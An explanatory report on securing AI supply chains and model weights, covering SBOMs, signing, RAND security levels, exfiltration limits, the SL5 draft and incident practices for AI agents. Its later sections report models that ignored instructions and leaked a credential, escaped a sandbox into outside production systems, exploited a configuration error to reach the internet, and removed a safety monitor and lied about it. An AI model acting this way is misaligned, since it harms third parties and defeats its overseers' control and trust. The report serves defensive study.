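A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of a product's components. When researchers find a flaw in a library, a company can search its SBOMs to see which products use that library. Booth and colleagues recommend tracking a model's provenance, including the libraries, frameworks and pipelines used to build it, and suggest an SBOM as one way to do so. They also want developers to document any training data whose provenance is unknown.

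The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for AI software bills of materials (SBOMs) on 12 May 2026. These are voluntary and add to the general elements for all software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners updated that general list on 29 July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

The G7 group sorts its elements into seven clusters. The first describes the SBOM itself, including its author, signature, date and the development stage at which the author generated it. The others cover the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance. The fields for each model include its producer, version, licence, file hash, training properties and any earlier model it came from. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*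 (2026), a law firm's summary, lists provenance and sensitivity among the dataset fields.

Much of this information is missing in practice. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated SBOMs for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, using what their repositories disclosed. Every SBOM had the required fields, which cover only its basic structure and the model's identity. The SBOMs often lacked meaningful descriptions and information about limitations, safety risks and environmental impact. The study used an existing generator's scoring system, so its results do not measure compliance with the G7 elements.

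Even a complete SBOM mainly lists software components. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that an SBOM does not show which tools produced a change or whether a person reviewed it. A developer needs attestations to record that information.

### A base model replaced on a mirror

Suppose a laboratory wants to fine-tune a base model that another company has signed. It downloads the model from a mirror, where an attacker has replaced it with a backdoored version. The laboratory got the company's signing identity directly from the company. Which check fails depends on what else the attacker does.

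| Attacker's action | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| Replaces the weights only | The new file's digest does not match the manifest |
| Also changes the manifest | The company's signature does not match the new manifest |
| Signs the new manifest under another identity | The signature is valid, but the signer is not the company |
| Removes the signature | The laboratory's policy rejects unsigned models |
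| Substitutes an older model that the company did sign | All the signature checks pass, so the laboratory must have specified the version or digest in advance |

CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. The example suggests that this is true only if the developer knows whose signature to expect and rejects any model without it. That policy would be hard to apply across a hub where few publishers sign. Sigstore's design also lets users leave verification to the hub, but then they are trusting the distributor again.

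### When the signer's own pipeline is compromised

The attacker could instead break into the company's network and change the script that converts finished weights into the release format, so that it also inserts a backdoor. The release workflow would then hash the altered weights, obtain its usual certificate, sign the manifest and add an entry to the log. Every check at the laboratory would pass. If the attacker placed the script in the company's approved repository, even the build attestation would be accurate. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders altered software during the build and SolarWinds' normal process then signed it, although CoSAI mentions the attack as an example of leaked signing keys.

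Someone who quantises another company's model can create the same problem without breaking into anything. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest quantiser can put a valid signature on a backdoored file. The signature shows who released the file, but not that it was faithfully produced from the original weights.

Supporters of signing can reply that a signature still helps after someone discovers the attack, because users can find other models from the same signer and stop trusting them. Preventing the attack takes further measures.

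Isolated builds, as in SLSA level 3, would help if the attacker controlled only one job. Without access to the signing key, the attacker could not forge a record naming the approved script, so a reviewer might notice that the script had been altered. Isolation would not help if the attacker had got the change approved or had taken over the build service. Long training runs are also harder to document than ordinary builds, because engineers may restart a run, skip faulty data or change a setting halfway through, and the record has to include each intervention.

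Another answer is to have independent people repeat the build and compare the results. This works well for ordinary software. Liu and Tsai cite tests in which more than 96% of packages in one version of the Debian operating system were identical when rebuilt. Repeating a large pretraining run would cost too much for most outsiders, and even then the result might not match. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding 0.4 and 0.4 first and then adding 100 gives 101. A training cluster may add numbers in a different order each time, and small differences can grow over many steps.

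Liu and Tsai ran into this problem with quantisation, a much smaller job. They tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that disclosed unusually complete information. The model pages gave enough information to reproduce only one. Adding two missing details let them reproduce seven exactly on one common type of processor. The first was which format the publisher had used for each part of the model. The second was whether the compiler had combined multiplication and addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice.

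They also tried to recreate a calibration file, which the quantiser makes by running the model over sample text and adding up statistics. None of the new file's 186 entries exactly matched the original, although the typical difference was only about 0.005%. Using the new file changed 141 of the quantised model's 335 arrays of weights. This suggests that a full training run would be even harder to repeat exactly.

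Accepting small differences would let attackers hide their changes. In Liu and Tsai's tests, evenly spread tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as normal variation, and a targeted change could escape detection altogether.

A developer could save money by repeating only some segments of a training run, each starting from a saved checkpoint. If it repeats *k* of *N* segments, chosen at random, and an attacker has tampered with *m* of them, the chance of missing every tampered segment is roughly (1 − *k*/*N*)^*m*. With 1,000 segments and ten tampered with, the developer would need to repeat about 260 for a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. With only one tampered with, it would need to repeat 950. It would still have to distinguish tampering from rounding differences in each segment it repeats.

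Hardware attestation can provide evidence of how a model was trained without repeating the training. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Erfan and colleagues describe AICert, a system that links training settings, dataset hashes and the resulting model in this way. Such a system could reveal that a job had run an unapproved script, but it could not show that an approved script was harmless or that a correctly identified dataset was free of poisoned data. The developer would also have to trust the hardware manufacturer and use attestation on every machine that could affect the weights.

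These measures can complement one another. In the example of the altered conversion script, the company could have signed the weights at the end of training and asked an independent team to repeat only the conversion. The team's result would have differed from the company's. Liu and Tsai reproduced a similar conversion exactly for the one model they tried. If the attacker had altered the training run instead, the two results would have matched and the backdoor would have remained.

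## The view that protection must match the strongest likely attacker

Signatures and attestations help a laboratory detect a false or altered model, but they do not stop anyone from copying a genuine one. The protection needed against copying depends on who is likely to try it. Measures that keep out an amateur may not even slow an intelligence agency that can bribe an administrator or tamper with a server before delivery.

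*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) turned this idea into a scale. RAND focused on weights because a thief who has them avoids almost all the cost of building the model. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with stolen weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. Weights are also easier to guard than most other artefacts. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources, but the weights form a very large file that few people need to read directly.

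RAND also prefers fixed levels to guidance that lets each organisation set its own standard. It considers that freedom reasonable when a company is responsible only for its own finances, but problematic when a theft could harm the public.

### Attackers, routes and levels

RAND groups hacking operations by resources and skills into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each security level is the protection an organisation needs against the category with the same number, and includes all the measures from the levels below.

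| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Restrict and log access to the weights; require a second login factor |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack opportunistically | Keep weights only on servers; manage encryption keys centrally; hire outsiders to test the defences |
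| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Keep a few central copies; narrow the interfaces to them; run an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Store weights on separate machines; cap outgoing data in hardware; use confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolate the network completely; restrict suppliers severely; match the protection of top-secret information |

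The definitions become more cautious at the higher security levels. An SL4 system can "likely thwart" most of its attackers, while an SL5 system only has to make that claim plausible. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

RAND would add many controls to those that NIST and the supply-chain groups propose. NIST's framework for secure software development, which SP 800-218A extends, is only one of the controls that RAND's scale lists at SL2. SLSA level 3 is only one of those at SL4, and RAND warns that meeting this level does not rule out malicious code from the supplier.

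RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights. Many would work against any company, such as exploiting outdated software, tricking an employee into revealing a password, or finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Other routes include bribery, listening to the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off, and armed break-ins. Strong defences against one route do not make up for weak defences against another, because a thief needs only one route that works.

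RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry to decide which level each measure belongs in. The experts helped score each attack route from 1 to 5 for each category of attacker, based on how likely a single operation using that route was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. RAND then generally placed a measure in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks, and adjusted the results with the experts. Eight routes scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company could be well defended against criminals without having considered those routes.

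These scores are rough summaries of opinion, and the experts agreed much less about states than about criminals. Some thought SL3 was enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND argues that the scores probably understate the threat because most attacks by well-resourced states never become public. That may well be right, but the lack of public cases also leaves outsiders with little evidence to check the top two levels.

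### Fewer people and narrower interfaces

At SL3, insiders become part of the threat, so RAND first recommends reducing the number of people who can access the weights. It suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy them, and no more than 50 should have direct access on an isolated network. Up to 100 could run their own code on the weights, with limited output. Some of the experts wanted the total cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

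Better interfaces can ease this conflict by letting researchers use the weights without reading them, which reduces the risk those researchers pose. RAND offers three options for SL3, and every route to the weights must use at least one.

- **Reviewed functions.** The security team approves a small set of operations. Customers can send text and receive text. Researchers who fine-tune the model can send inputs forward through it and corrections backward, but cannot open the file.
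- **Capped output.** Researchers run any code they like on a machine that holds the weights, but only a small amount of data can leave it.
- **An isolated room.** Researchers work freely on computers with no outside connection, and guards make sure that no storage device enters or leaves.

A function can look harmless to a reviewer and still let someone extract the model's weights. For example, if a function returns a single weight, someone can call it a trillion times. RAND warns that a researcher could also extract the weights through a function that scores the model by any formula the researcher supplies.

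Many existing tools fail all three tests because they need full access to the weights, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Interpretability researchers look for hidden behaviour in models, so a laboratory that denies them access to the weights could improve its security but understand its models less well. The isolated room avoids this problem, but it costs more and is hard to expand.

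### Limits on outgoing data

The size of the weights gives defenders an advantage. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. An attacker using a connection of 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) per second could copy the whole model in about 27 minutes. At 1 megabyte per second, the same theft would take about 23 days, which gives the security team far longer to notice it.

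RAND proposes much lower limits. At SL3, it suggests that the data leaving the capped machines each year should total less than 1% of the size of the weights. At SL4, a hardware limit, such as a deliberately slow cable, holds all network connections to about 5% of that size a year. At SL5, no more than 50 GB a month may leave the isolated network by any route, including discs and paper.

A thief can reduce the amount of data to copy. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only four bits per weight, which would shrink this model to 500 GB. Many large models also consist partly of specialised sections called experts, and RAND suggests that even a quarter of the weights, or 125 GB after compression, might provide dangerous capabilities.

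| Limit | Full model (2 TB) | Four bits per weight (500 GB) | A quarter of that (125 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 1 MB per second | 23 days | 6 days | 35 hours |
| 50 GB a month (SL5) | 3 years 4 months | 10 months | 2½ months |
| 5% of 2 TB a year (SL4) | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |
| 1% of 2 TB a year (SL3) | 100 years | 25 years | 6 years 3 months |

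RAND therefore advises developers to base the percentages on an effective size at least ten times smaller than the real one. For this model, the SL4 limit would fall from 100 GB a year to 10 GB or less, and copying 125 GB would take at least 12 years.

The SL5 monthly cap looks too generous for a model of this size, since over a year it allows out six times as much data as 5% of 2 TB. SL5 also includes the SL4 limit on network connections and requires several people to approve any data that leaves, so the cap would matter most if those reviewers failed. A developer should probably scale the cap to its model instead of copying the SL5 figure.

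RAND's suggested allowance for researchers has a similar weakness. It would let each approved researcher take out 1 GB a month, across perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than 40 years to remove the 500 GB version, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in ten months. The laboratory needs to limit the total amount taken out as well as the amount each person takes.

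A slow theft also risks yielding an outdated model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, a rival could match a five-year-old model with less than a hundredth of the original computing power, so stealing it over five years would make little sense. Over 15 months, the computing power needed would fall only to about a quarter, so the theft might still be worthwhile.

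The thief also needs the file to stay the same during the copying, because pieces from different versions would not fit together. Old checkpoints never change, which is a good reason to delete those nobody needs or move them offline.

Low output limits work only if legitimate output is also small. A cap of 100 GB a year allows about 274 MB a day, or 137,000 answers of 2 kilobytes each. A popular chatbot would need many times that, and the stricter cap of 10 GB would allow only a tenth as many answers. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. Both groups could be right about different systems, because a low cap suits a cluster that trains a model and returns short progress reports much better than one that serves the public.

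An output limit also cannot stop distillation, in which someone trains an imitation on the model's answers. The answers are legitimate output, so the person collecting them does not need access to the weights.

### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt them before using them. An administrator or intruder who controls the server can then read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware, the trusted execution environment described earlier.

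The laboratory checks an attestation of the hardware's identity and software before it sends any encrypted data. The hardware then decrypts the weights inside the protected area, performs the calculation and releases only the answer. The server's operator can switch the machine off but should not be able to read the weights.

RAND sets three conditions for using confidential computing at SL4. The protected area must resist physical attacks, the key that encrypts the weights must never leave that area, and the area must run only approved, signed code that cannot output the weights or the key.

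The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step, although it was not ready for production use on AI processors in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that memory isolation and code checking on NVIDIA's Blackwell processors still depend on the server's central processor. Commercial products are also not designed to withstand physical attacks, so they do not meet RAND's first condition.

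Thiergart and colleagues also warn of composition attacks, which combine several permitted operations to get data out. For example, one approved program might select any block of weights and another might report a block's average. An attacker could read the whole model by selecting blocks of one weight each and reporting their averages. One possible answer is to have people check programs in combination as well as individually before approving them, but that makes the system harder to build.

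### Isolated networks and the draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI laboratories, data centre operators and chip suppliers among its participants. The group wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 of the draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

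They describe an OC5 operation as comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and access to a state's existing spying network. Their standard is also broader than RAND's was in 2024, because it covers research secrets as well as weights, and sabotage as well as theft.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 that keeps the wording of each control and adds stricter instructions. The view that protection must match the attacker therefore does not require developers to abandon NIST's catalogue. Thiergart and colleagues accept that most controls from existing high-security baselines are also necessary, and plan to add a detailed mapping later.

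The design has two layers of isolation. The outer layer is a network with no external connections, where staff and AI models can write code and run experiments. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the protected models and every system that reads their weights directly. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so a thief who gets past the other defences can still copy the weights only very slowly.

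A researcher who wants to try a new way of fine-tuning can develop the code on the outer network with a less sensitive model, then submit it for testing and signing. The enclave runs the code on the protected model and returns a short summary of the results. If the code has a mistake that would take a minute to fix on an ordinary cluster, the corrected version could need another round of approval.

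Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save outgoing capacity, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. They say that the cap assumes a model much larger than the output people need from it. They expect this to hold for a laboratory that is close to automating its own research, because the model's main value would then come from internal work instead of sales to the public. A laboratory that depends on customer traffic would need a different arrangement for the models it sells.

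The cap creates a serious problem for training across several sites. Machines that train one model together have to exchange updates about as large as the model. For the trillion-weight model, one uncompressed exchange of 2 TB would take 20 years at 100 GB a year. Thiergart and colleagues require staff to carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives, and concede that this may make training across sites infeasible. They have asked for evidence on whether well-encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough against a state.

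Two other questions remain open. One is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The draft has five tiers of vetting and requires two people with the highest clearance to be present in protected areas, but a company cannot investigate applicants as a state can. The other is how to screen training data for hidden attacks before it enters the network. Isolating the network makes theft much harder, but poisoned data can still get in through approved data transfers. The draft requires screening, although Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

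### Protecting research ideas as well as weights

A thief may not need the weights if they can steal algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's levels to these insights. They identify 44 routes for stealing them and define five matching levels of protection.

Limits on outgoing data are of little use here, because a valuable idea may fit in one sentence. It can leak through a conversation at a conference or a glance at someone's screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know a whole method. They think a laboratory could reach their third level while operating much like an ordinary company. The top two levels could restrict researchers' travel and communication, and would probably disrupt daily work more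 than the same levels of protection for weights.

A company can choose different levels of protection for its model weights and its ideas. That makes sense because the two need different defences, but a company that protects only one may let an attacker catch up more easily by stealing the other.

### What NIST and FAI found in AI data centres

NIST has begun to study the data centres that all these measures run on. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has an overlay, and divides a data centre into four zones. The draft, SP 800-239, came out in July 2026, and comments closed on 25 September.

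- **The computing zone** prepares data and trains and runs models.
- **The data storage zone** holds datasets, checkpoints and finished models.
- **The access zone** handles logins, users' requests and transfers to and from the outside world.
- **The management zone** lets administrators configure the machines, schedule jobs and monitor activity.

Some of the threats Guo and Tomlinson describe come from sharing hardware. If one customer's job leaves data in a processor's memory, the next customer may be able to read it. Other threats come from suppliers, insiders and links between sites. Guo and Tomlinson also warn about silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip produces wrong results without triggering an error.

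They pay particular attention to baseboard management controllers, small separate processors on a server's main circuit board that let administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. A controller works independently of the operating system and can change how the server starts up, so an intruder who takes one over may be able to plant malicious code that survives a full reinstallation.

Their proposals include tighter control of the access zone, extensive logging, and human approval for critical actions such as releasing a model. They also recommend confidential computing and hardware that checks software before it runs. For some high-security centres, they suggest limiting how fast data enters and leaves. They do not say which level of attacker each measure is meant to stop.

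At one point, Guo and Tomlinson overstate the value of zero trust, an approach that checks every user, device and request afresh. They write that it prevents an attacker who has broken into one component from stealing the model. RAND takes the more believable view that zero trust is needed in some form at every level from SL1 upwards, but together with many other measures.

Guo and Tomlinson's SP 800-239 covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and cooling, staff and most supply-chain security to a separate effort. The attackers RAND describes may use any of these. A bribed technician, for example, could still steal the model weights from a laboratory that followed every suggestion in SP 800-239.

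*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US policy organisation, compares widely used security standards with the operation of data centres that train the most capable models. The standards remain useful, but they were not designed for AI training, and FAI identifies several gaps.

The first concerns traffic inside the cluster. Companies usually inspect data as it enters or leaves their network or moves between sections of it. During training, thousands of processors exchange data so quickly that inspection may be infeasible, and the equipment often has no suitable place to do it. The SL5 draft's partial answer is to encrypt this internal traffic and cap what leaves the enclave, so the security team can limit theft without reading every exchange. The cap does not help against an intruder sabotaging the training from inside.

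FAI also worries that an intruder who reaches the network used by management controllers may be able to spread across the whole cluster. It recommends isolating that network and treating it as one of the most sensitive systems in the building. Checkpoints are another weak point because existing standards don't adequately cover who may read or change them. FAI wants developers to protect checkpoint storage as strictly as their most privileged systems, and to prepare specific plans for weight theft and checkpoint tampering.

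This study compares documents, so it cannot show how often attackers exploit these gaps. Its findings on the management controllers match those of Guo and Tomlinson, and both studies conclude that AI data centres lack established standards of their own.

### Which baseline developers should start from

FAI recommends starting with the high-impact baseline from SP 800-53 and adding any further controls that AI clusters need. NIST's January 2026 outline for predictive AI starts from the moderate baseline and assumes that exfiltration may do less harm during training. The two approaches appear to conflict.

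They mostly address different questions. NIST wrote the outline for organisations that use and fine-tune predictive AI, such as a company that predicts equipment failures or an employer that screens CVs. Few intelligence agencies would spend years trying to steal such models, so the outline is poor evidence of what NIST will recommend to a laboratory that trains a leading language model.

NIST might wrongly carry the moderate baseline over into its overlay for developers, because the outline presents that baseline as an assumption for the whole series. Under NIST's own rating method, a laboratory's system would be high-impact if its stolen weights could cause severe harm.

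Starting from the high baseline would not be enough, because it does not address insiders or persistent attackers either. Neither the moderate nor the high baseline includes SC-7(10), the control against exfiltration. Thiergart and colleagues add this control and base their cap on outgoing data on it. The cap also applies during training, a phase the outline leaves out.

The baselines reflect how much harm a loss would cause, while RAND's security levels reflect who might cause it, so a developer needs to consider both. For the most capable models, the high baseline plus controls chosen for a named class of attacker is a much safer starting point than the moderate baseline. A firm that trains a small model to predict equipment failures can reasonably stay with the moderate baseline.

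### What developers have committed to

Leading developers began linking security to their models' capabilities before RAND published its scale. RAND cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023. Under such policies, a company commits to stronger protections as its models become more capable and dangerous. These policies often name the attackers a model should withstand, but RAND found in 2024 that they did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. RAND offered its levels as a rough blueprint for such plans.

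Developers' actual security is harder to establish. The speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk on data centres and closed models, guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4, but acknowledged that no laboratory had said so publicly. If the guess was right, most were still some way from withstanding even the routine operations of a capable state.

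Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft. Being named in the acknowledgements does not commit either company to following the draft, and the Task Force says that being named does not necessarily mean endorsement.

A commitment to a level is also hard to check. RAND did not write its benchmarks as a pass-or-fail standard, so two companies could both claim SL3 with quite different defences. This may change. The agenda NIST (2026) published for a July workshop on AI data centre security includes a talk called "RAND SL3 Standard", one on the SL5 overlay and one on a framework from NIST's own AI centre. A published standard would let companies make more precise promises, whether voluntary or required by law.

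### Cost, slower research and open-weight models

The most obvious objection is cost. RAND expects a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5% of the workforce if that is larger, at SL3 and about 100 people at SL4. If each person cost $400,000 a year, an SL4 team would cost $40 million, roughly a fifth of the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. A company that trains models on that scale could afford the team, but a university group could not. Special buildings and hardware would add a good deal more to the cost.

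RAND's scale describes what each level of protection takes and leaves the choice of level to others, so it does not require every developer to reach the top. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, and the experts largely agreed on them. The case for spending on SL4 or SL5 depends on how much harm a stolen model could do, which is much harder to judge.

SL5 may be beyond a single company's means. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach it and warns that AI will also make less well-funded attackers more dangerous. If he is right about that, SL3 may protect a laboratory that plans only for today's criminals for less time than expected.

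A stronger objection is that this protection slows research. At SL4, RAND wants at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to code that accesses the weights. At SL5, engineers might have to leave a failed service down because connecting an outside device to diagnose it would be too risky. A company that accepts these delays may fall behind rivals that do not. multipliercg reports in *Securing AI from exfiltration* that laboratories' security teams are trying to improve protection without slowing development.

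A developer can avoid much of this burden by limiting the strictest measures to its most dangerous models and letting researchers use less capable ones elsewhere. The SL5 draft does this with its two layers. A developer can also prepare for SL5 now and decide later whether to operate at that level. Shielded buildings and secure chips take years to obtain, so a developer that waits until it needs them cannot catch up quickly. Preparing is still expensive, but it disrupts daily research much less than operating at SL5 before there is a clear need.

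The last objection is that secrecy is pointless when developers publish their weights. RAND agrees for published models and excludes them from its scale. multipliercg observes that most known Chinese frontier models are openly available. If an open model is nearly as capable as a closed one, an attacker gains little by stealing the closed one, and its developer would struggle to justify protecting it at SL5. The argument for secrecy is strongest when a closed model can do something dangerous that no open model can.

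Even a developer that plans to publish its model's weights has reasons to keep them secure until release. It may discover during testing that the model is too dangerous to publish, but withholding it will not contain it if someone has already taken a copy. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time has leaked irreversibly. The developer also needs restricted write access, reviewed code and protected checkpoints to keep attackers from altering the weights.

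## The view that AI agents in the pipeline must be restrained like insiders

RAND designed its limits on access to the weights mainly with human insiders in mind. But AI agents inside laboratories now do some of the same work, such as writing code and running experiments, and they have credentials for internal systems. An agent with a researcher's permissions can do much of what the researcher can without having to break in.

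In May 2026, a researcher at OpenAI was working on a formal mathematical proof with an internal model. The model could not finish the proof and suggested getting another team's work instead. The researcher told it twice to build the proof itself. The model agreed but still tried to get the other team's work, and in doing so exposed the researcher's access credential in a public code repository. Infobae's *OpenAI frenó el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados tras un escape* (2026) reports that the company disabled every employee's keys as a precaution and took the model out of service for two weeks.

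A larger incident became public in July. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, which recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions. OpenAI had not been monitoring every run in which a model could use tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had extended its monitoring and paused some training for two weeks.

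The comparison with insiders is useful up to a point. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* describes an ordinary insider-threat programme as identifying critical assets, controlling and tracking access, assessing the risk that individuals pose, and working with people who may be heading towards harm. The first two carry over easily to agents, but deterrence does not, because an agent has no job or liberty to lose. However, a laboratory can record an agent's every action and stop all its copies at once, which it can't do with employees. It may need to stop them all because a fault in one copy is probably present in the others.

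### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that arise while developers train or evaluate agents. The practices are mainly for organisations whose agents work on long tasks with little human supervision. The table summarises the National Law Review's account of them.

| Phase | Practices | Examples |
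|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational readiness | Limit access; hold drills; assess the risks before a run starts |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Watch the model, its software, the machine and the network; attack the monitors to find weaknesses |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting down unwanted activity | Preserve weights and logs; stop the agent and pause similar ones |
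| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before restarting | Rebuild from trusted copies; check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Working with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | Warn the owners of compromised systems; share lessons and near misses |

The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits on their task or the measures that keep people in charge. A control incident originates in the AI system, whereas a cyberattack targets a computer system or its information. The same event can be both. If a laboratory's agent breaks into another company's server, the laboratory has had a control incident but has not been attacked, while the other company has had an ordinary intrusion.

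An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies count the action as instructed, so the attack is not primarily a control incident. Staff may not know the cause when an alarm goes off, so they should stop the agent and preserve the evidence in either case. Afterwards, they should search for the attacker if the agent was hijacked, or look more closely at the model's training and at other agents built on the model if the action was uninstructed.

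NIST was already working towards this distinction. At a workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, separated attacks on AI from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may divide its main incident-response guide, SP 800-61, in a similar way.

### Permissions and containment for a working agent

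Most of the technical measures are familiar from ordinary security. Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to find out why a training run keeps crashing. Unlike the pretraining job in the least-privilege example, the agent chooses its own steps, so the laboratory has to decide what the task should require and allow only that.

The agent should have its own account instead of using the researcher's. The logs then show which of them did what, and the laboratory can cancel the agent's access without locking out the researcher. For this task, the account could read the run's code and error logs but not the weights. The agencies give particular attention to any way an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored, because either could put a working copy of the model where nobody is watching it.

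The agent should also work on a machine that the laboratory creates for the task and destroys afterwards, along with any program the agent has left there to restart later. Network access should go through a monitored gateway that permits only approved destinations, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes. An approved connection can still be a weak point. In July, OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw in a supporting service, so developers need to test those services as thoroughly as the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the agent runs.

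Logs are useful only if the agent cannot change them, so the laboratory should store them on a system outside the agent's permissions. It can also plant canaries, such as a decoy file that no legitimate task would open, to detect when an agent exceeds its limits. Monitors need protection too. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* mentions an OpenAI coding agent that removed a safety monitor and then lied about it.

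Stopping the agent may take more than switching off its machine, because the agent may have started work elsewhere or obtained credentials for other services. Participants in NIST's May workshop raised this problem, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The laboratory should revoke the agent's credentials and look for anything it left behind. An executive at the security company Mitiga points out in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices tell a laboratory to revoke only the credentials it controls. An outside company whose systems the agent has entered must revoke its own, which it can do only after learning of the intrusion.

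Before restarting, staff should check that the monitors, network restrictions and shutdown mechanism work. They can also replay the incident to see whether the repaired controls would catch it. If the incident happened during training, they have to avoid rewarding the behaviour or teaching the model to hide it better. The agencies call this "training-safe recovery".

Investigators may also need checkpoints from before and after an incident, so a laboratory that deletes old ones to prevent theft should move these offline instead.

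### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI had been tightening its controls for two months when another model got past them on 20 September. The research model, which was still in training, was trying to identify who wrote a blog post from a few biographical clues. After its search tool returned nothing useful, the model found a configuration error that gave it limited internet access, and used that access to send questions to a public chatbot. Its goal was harmless, and it had not been instructed to leave its environment.

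OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour at 10:02, twelve minutes after it happened, and a person confirmed the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that this led to confusion about whether the run should have been stopped, and staff ended it manually only at 12:34. In August, OpenAI had said it expected teams to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false, but this stop took about five times as long.

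OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a run is safe enough to proceed. The case rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it checked the repair and tested its defences. It resumed on 1 October but said it would not continue training the model involved.

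During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any further reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results, on its most advanced models. Its other proposals include storing records of agents' actions where nobody can overwrite them, and pausing a run automatically after a serious alert. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that OpenAI would hide a model's written reasoning from automated graders. If graders rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, the model might learn to leave out its real plans, which would make monitoring harder.

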